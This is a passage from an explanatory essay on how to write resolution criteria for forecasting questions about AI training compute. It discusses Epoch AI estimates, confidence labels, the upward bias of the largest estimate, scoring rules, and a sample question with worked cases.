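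| Source withdrawn | 10^27 FLOP before June 2027 | Platform closed before the deadline | The criteria had a substitute for Epoch AI but not for the administrators |
| Estimate disputed | Avogadro's number by the end of 2019 | No | Some estimates for AlphaStar were above the threshold |
| Estimate disputed | Public model of 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2025 | Still at 28% in March 2026 | Estimates for Grok 4 differed by a factor of ten or more |

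## How should resolution criteria be written?

Several of the questions above left unclear whether forecasters should predict the compute a developer actually used or the figure a source would publish. A question writer has to settle this first, because most of the other clauses depend on it.

### True value or published value

Most readers want to know the true value. A policymaker who looks up the chance of a 10^27 FLOP training run wants to know about the run itself, not about a database entry. A question about the true value also keeps its meaning if the source makes a mistake or shuts down. Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, a guide for reviewers of draft questions, a named source counts as evidence for the "true answer" unless the question writer stresses otherwise. The exception is a question about the source's own behaviour, such as when the World Health Organization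 will declare a pandemic over.

If a question resolves on a model's true training compute, people outside the company that trained it may never learn the value. Administrators then have to cancel the question or make a judgement that forecasters couldn't have predicted.

A question is much easier to resolve if its answer is a published figure. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* rule out most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That is enough time to look up a database entry, but not to estimate the compute of an undocumented model.

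The drawback of resolving on published estimates is that people end up forecasting what the estimator will publish. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a 2022 tournament question on how efficiently developers could train image classifiers. The reference table had last changed in May 2019, when it showed a 44-fold improvement since 2012. One team calculated that the past trend would bring this to 382-fold by the end of 2024. On another team, the member with the lowest forecasts allowed for long periods without progress because the table rarely changed. A forecaster who expected no more updates should have answered 44, even if they agreed with the others about the technology.

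Most questions on training compute are better resolved on the published value, as long as the title makes this clear. "Will Epoch AI list a model with at least 10^27 FLOP?" is a less exciting title than "Will a company train a model with 10^27 FLOP?", but administrators can check the answer.

### How far apart the two can be

Epoch AI's confidence labels make it possible to put rough numbers on the difference. Suppose the true value has a log-normal distribution around the estimate, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The label's factor f covers 90% of that curve, so it lies 1.645 standard deviations from the centre:

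σ = ln f / 1.645.

This gives a σ of 0.67 for Confident, 1.40 for Likely and 2.10 for Speculative. The chance that the true value exceeds a threshold T, given an estimate E, is

P = Φ(ln(E/T) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Grok 4's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is half of 10^27, and ln 0.5 is −0.69. With a Confident label, that is 1.04 standard deviations below the threshold, so the chance is 15%.

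| Estimate (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Under 0.1% | 5% | 14% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 10^27 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × 10^27 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 3 × 10^27 | 95% | 78% | 70% |

To be 95% sure that a model exceeded a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, an administrator would need an estimate of at least that threshold multiplied by the label's full factor. This is 3 × 10^27 FLOP for a Confident entry, 10^28 for a Likely one and 3.1 × 10^28 for a Speculative one.

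A yes-or-no resolution can exaggerate a small difference between estimates near the threshold. With a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, a Confident estimate of 9 × 10^26 FLOP implies a 44% chance that the true compute exceeded it, and a Confident estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 implies a 56% chance. A question settled by the estimate alone would resolve No in the first case and Yes in the second.

These percentages depend on the accuracy of Epoch AI's labels, which are broad categories rather than measured error rates. A label may also reflect uncertainty about a model's size or data instead of its compute.

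### Why the largest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose ten developers each train a model with exactly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and an outsider estimates all ten with independent errors of Confident size. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, but a question about the largest run uses only the highest. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and

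e^(1.54 × 0.67) ≈ 2.8.

The top estimate will therefore be about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 2.8 times the truth. (This is the geometric mean. The ordinary average is about 3.0 times.)

The same problem affects a question about whether *any* model has passed a threshold. If every developer had stopped at half the threshold of 10^27 FLOP, each of the ten estimates would still have a 15% chance of landing above it by mistake. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%, so the question would probably resolve Yes.

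Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyse this effect in business decisions, where the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated. They correct for it by combining each estimate with the value expected beforehand. If large runs usually take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and this expectation is as uncertain as the estimate, the two get equal weight. An estimate of 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP then falls to about 6.5 × 10^26, the geometric mean of the two. Resolution criteria can't easily include such a correction, because the answer would depend on the administrator's expectations.

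The bias is probably smaller than 2.8 times. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all ten estimates, for example because the estimator assumed the same utilisation for each, the factor falls to about 2.1. Epoch AI also fills some gaps by comparing a model with typical training runs, which pulls unusual estimates towards the middle. The runs may also differ in size, and if one model took ten times as much compute as another, errors of the size expected for Confident estimates would reverse their order less than 1% of the time. If the model trained with the most compute has no estimate, its absence would bias the published maximum downwards.

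A question writer can make a false crossing less likely by choosing a threshold well above the existing cluster of estimates. At 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the chance of a false crossing among the ten models falls from 80% to about 4%. But a threshold can be so high that everyone forecasts No. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide published by Parallel, lists this as a common failure and recommends values that leave the outcome as uncertain as possible.

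### What the question counts

The criteria should name an accounting rule, because different rules can put the same model on different sides of a threshold. A question about Epoch AI's figure can adopt Epoch AI's rule, but it should also name the database field. Epoch AI includes fine-tuning in its training compute field, but its estimation guide says that fine-tuning compute goes in a separate column. An administrator who added the two columns might count the same operations twice. Only 260 of the 3,731 models have an entry in the fine-tuning column, so the problem would seldom arise, but one sentence in the criteria can prevent it.

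The criteria should also state that a multiply-add counts as two operations and that operations count equally in every number format. They should say whether a figure exactly at the threshold counts, and whether administrators take rounded figures at face value, since a developer that reports "10^27 FLOP" may have used 9.6 × 10^26.

A single word in a question's definition can change the answer. The Metaculus community gave a 90% chance to *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026* (Barnett, 2020), which resolved Yes in March 2022. A similar question limited to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, stood at 15%.

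The criteria should say whether the threshold applies to one model or a whole family. If a company announces that it used 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train a large model and three smaller ones, the total doesn't show that any one of them took 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI gives each model its own entry, so a question can require a single entry to meet the threshold.

Resolution criteria are harder to write for models that developers keep updating. One team in the 2022 tournament doubted that the idea of a single AI experiment would still make sense by 2050, because developers might improve long-lived models bit by bit. Epoch AI includes the compute of a reused base model, so five successive rounds of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could add up to 10^27 FLOP without any unusually large run. A question about the size of clusters should therefore be limited to one continuous run, while a question about the finished model should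 count the total.

If a question depends on developers' nationality, its criteria should list the developers or explain how to classify them. Epoch AI marks organisations linked to several countries as "Multinational", so a filter that removes only entries marked "United States of America" could count a partly American organisation as non-US.

### Which source, and when to read it

A question about the true value should resolve on the developer's own statement first, then on an outside estimate, then on the decision of a named panel. For a question about the published value, using one source is simpler because administrators don't have to choose between two conflicting numbers. The developer's statement will normally still affect the outcome, since Epoch AI copies a developer's figure into its database when there is one.

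The criteria need a rule for relative claims such as "ten times more compute than our last model", which are often ambiguous. Metaculus advises against questions that depend on someone's choice of words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. A figure in FLOP meets that standard, but "ten times more" doesn't. The simplest rule is to count a relative claim only if the resolution source has converted it to FLOP. A question that accepts such claims directly should require that the developer making the claim has also published the baseline in FLOP.

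Upper limits also need a little care. A statement that a model took "no more than 10^26 FLOP" can show that it didn't reach a higher threshold, but not that it reached a lower one. It may also be unclear what the limit covers. According to backslashN, only a separate social media post clarified that Anthropic's limit for most of its 2026 models included post-training.

A database also changes over time, so the criteria should specify the date on which it will be read. Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels in June 2024 and clarified its criterion for "frontier" models in May 2025. Even after that clarification, Epoch AI's *Overview* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, while the list of fields uses the top five, so a question about the number of frontier models could have two answers on the same day.

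Resolution criteria should name a single date for reading the database, so that only the figures on that day matter. Administrators should save a copy of the database then, so that anyone can check the result later. If a question instead resolves Yes as soon as the database shows a qualifying figure, a mistake can settle it. For example, an analyst might enter 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in June and correct it to 7 × 10^26, below the threshold, in July. Resolving on the first qualifying figure means using the highest estimate over time as well as across models, which makes false Yes answers more likely.

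### Dates and late estimates

The criteria have to specify whether the date of training, announcement or release counts. Epoch AI's "Publication date" can be the date of publication, announcement or release. Epoch AI enters the 15th when only the month is known, and 1 July when only the year is known. A model known only to have come out in 2027 would miss a deadline of 31 May 2027, even if it came out in February. Setting the deadline at the end of a year avoids this.

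Estimates can come out long after a model's release, so the criteria should set a waiting period. The RAND Forecasting Initiative promised to wait for Epoch AI's estimate but didn't say how long. Three months after the deadline is probably enough for a major model that Epoch AI intends to estimate. A longer period would catch more late disclosures but delay forecasters' scores.

The Initiative's rule for scoring during the wait can reward people for misreporting their beliefs, because it excludes forecasts made after a model's publication date only if the model qualifies. Suppose a company releases a model with a 60% chance of qualifying, and there is a 10% chance that another model will qualify later if this one fails. The honest forecast is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%. But new forecasts are scored only if the first model fails, so forecasting 10% gives the best expected score. Anyone reading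 the crowd forecast at that point could be badly misled.

Metaculus forbids this kind of backdated closing when the timing of an event affects the outcome. A platform can instead count every forecast up to a fixed closing date. Some people will earn good scores by guessing what Epoch AI is about to publish, but that is legitimate in a question about published figures.

### When nothing settles the question

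If the database contains no estimate by the reading date, a question about published figures should resolve No, even if everyone suspects that a model qualifies. Forecasters knew from the title that they were predicting a published figure, and they could allow for the chance that none would be published. Administrators should also ignore weaker markers, such as Epoch AI's "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP" field, which includes models that may not have reached that amount.

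A question about the true value should not resolve No just because evidence is missing. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain too uncertain, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't fit them or a key assumption has failed. It doesn't score forecasts on the question in either case.

A source can also shut down before a question resolves. Unless the criteria specify otherwise, Metaculus administrators try to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one. Epoch AI has no obvious equivalent for training compute, so the question writer should name a substitute or a panel. For its most important questions, Metaculus sometimes appoints a "resolution council", a person or group authorised to decide the answer. Rethink Priorities describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear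 what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and the two sides had to bring in an arbiter. It is better to choose the arbiter at the start, before anyone knows which choice would favour them.

Questions based on laws need a similar clause. A writer interested in model size should state the threshold in FLOP rather than refer to a law's "reporting threshold," which the government may change. If the question is about what a government will announce, as in the one Metaculus annulled in 2025, the writer should specify whether it resolves No or is annulled if the rule is repealed. No is usually better, because a government that has repealed its rule probably won't make the announcement, and forecasters can estimate the chance of a repeal.

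Questions should rarely be voided. A question that counts only models published after it opens doesn't need a clause about older models like the RAND Forecasting Initiative's.

### How much confidence to require

To avoid false Yes answers, a question writer could accept only estimates that make it at least 95% likely that the model crossed the threshold. The table shows how this rule would affect models with a Likely label, assuming estimates scatter around the true value as widely as the label implies.

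| True compute (FLOP) | Chance of Yes if the estimate must reach 10^27 | Chance of Yes if it must reach 10^28 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 31% | 2% |
| 10^27 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 × 10^27 | 78% | 19% |
| 10^28 | 95% | 50% |

The stricter rule nearly eliminates false Yes answers, but it would wrongly resolve No for four out of five models trained with three times the threshold compute. It would be even stricter for Speculative entries. Developers that disclose the least tend to get the labels with the widest uncertainty, so questions would resolve No by default for the companies whose models people most want to forecast.

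Metaculus accepts a high burden of proof in some cases, but only if the question has a clear way to resolve either Yes or No. A rule that accepts only Confident entries technically meets this condition, but in practice it would mostly measure whether companies publish their chip-hours.

Ignoring the labels is therefore the better rule for a question about published figures, although it treats a weak estimate like a strong one. Epoch AI puts a question mark beside Speculative models on its graph to warn readers not to treat them as precise. Administrators could similarly report the label with the resolution, so that researchers studying forecasting accuracy can later analyse weakly supported answers separately.

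### Alternatives to a yes-or-no question

A numeric question has no threshold at which a small difference in the estimate flips the resolution. Forecasters give a probability distribution for the highest published estimate, and the platform scores them on the probability they gave to values near the result. Metaculus recommends a range wide enough to contain almost any plausible answer, with open ends if there is even a small chance that the answer falls outside it.

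Forecasters should make their distributions wider than their uncertainty about the true value. If a forecaster can predict the largest run's true compute only within a factor of 3, and the estimator may be off by another factor of 3, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 4.7. Numeric questions still have two other sources of error, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high and some entries may be missing.

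Partial resolution keeps the threshold but gives credit to both sides. Instead of Yes or No, the platform resolves the question to the probability π that a real crossing took place. With the Brier score, a forecast p then receives

S = π(1 − p)² + (1 − π)p².

Suppose the only candidate has a Confident estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, so π is 56%. A forecast of 80% scores 0.30 and one of 20% scores 0.38. If the estimate were 9 × 10^26 FLOP, the two scores would swap. Under ordinary resolution, the same small change would worsen the 80% forecast's score from 0.04 to 0.64.

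Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give a general version of this method. They were concerned with weather forecasts, where measurement errors can make the worse of two forecasts look better. Their correction averages the ordinary score over the possible true values, given the measurement. On average it gives the same result as scoring against the truth, so forecasters still do best by stating what they believe. An older correction by Ferro has the same average but varies at least as much from one measurement to the next.

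π is hard to choose. Naveau and Bessac's method requires a model of the measurement errors and a prior distribution for the true value. Changing the label on an estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from Confident to Speculative raises π from 15% to 37%, which changes everyone's score. Partial resolution is therefore better suited to a tournament run by a statistician than to an ordinary public question.

A question writer could also ask about something easier to observe than training compute, such as the capacity of a data centre. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation would take about 290,000 H100s, which would draw about 410 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. Outsiders can look for a site of that size even if the company says nothing about its models. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's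 largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Capacity shows only what a company could train. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month, enough to pass the 10^27 threshold in a week. But companies use most of their compute for other work, so the site could run for years without producing a model of that size. Power also doesn't convert to compute at a fixed rate, because newer chips do more operations per watt.

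For a question about capability, a direct measure may be more useful than compute or capacity. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's progress as log-perplexity, which is lower for better models. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. OpenAI measured these figures on its own test data. A question comparing several companies would need all of them to use the same text, and someone would have to check that none had trained on it.

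### A model question

Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE* has separate fields for the main criteria, primary and secondary sources, and fine print. The question below combines them. It is meant to open before 2027, and the writer would fill in the experts' names.

> **Will Epoch AI list a model published in 2027 with training compute of at least 10^27 FLOP?** This question resolves on Epoch AI's published figure, not the true value. It resolves Yes if, at 12:00 UTC on March 31, 2028, Epoch AI's AI Models database has an entry with a publication date in 2027 and at least 1e27 in the "Training compute (FLOP)" field. Otherwise it resolves No, even if a likely candidate has no estimate. Epoch AI's counting rules apply. Administrators will read each entry separately, add nothing from other fields and ignore confidence labels. Developers' statements, including relative claims, count only through Epoch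 AI's figure. Changes in law have no effect. Administrators will save a copy of the database when they resolve the question, and later revisions will not change the answer. If the database is offline or has gained no models for 90 days, [three named experts] will decide by majority whether any single model published in 2027 probably took at least 10^27 FLOP, counting pretraining and post-training. If they reach no majority by June 30, 2028, administrators will annul the question. Forecasting closes on December 31, 2027. All forecasts count until then.

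Suppose a company releases a model on 20 December 2027. Its technical report, published in February, gives a total of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, including 2 × 10^26 for generating synthetic data. Epoch AI copies the total into its database. The question resolves Yes because the administrators only have to read that database field, even though the figure should have been 9 × 10^26 under Epoch AI's own definition.

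In another case, a company uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP and discloses nothing. Epoch AI finds too little evidence for an estimate and leaves the field blank. The question resolves No, although the company did train a model with that much compute. A forecaster who was sure about the training run should still have given Yes a lower probability, because the company might disclose nothing.

Finally, suppose Epoch AI stops updating its database in November 2027. The experts find two outside estimates for the model most likely to qualify, 7 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. Two of the three experts think it probably passed the threshold, so the question resolves Yes. Forecasters may think that the experts' judgement about the true value is more likely to produce a Yes than the database would be. But if they put the chance that updates stop at 5%, even a 40-point difference between the probabilities of a Yes under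 the two methods should change their forecast by only 2 points.
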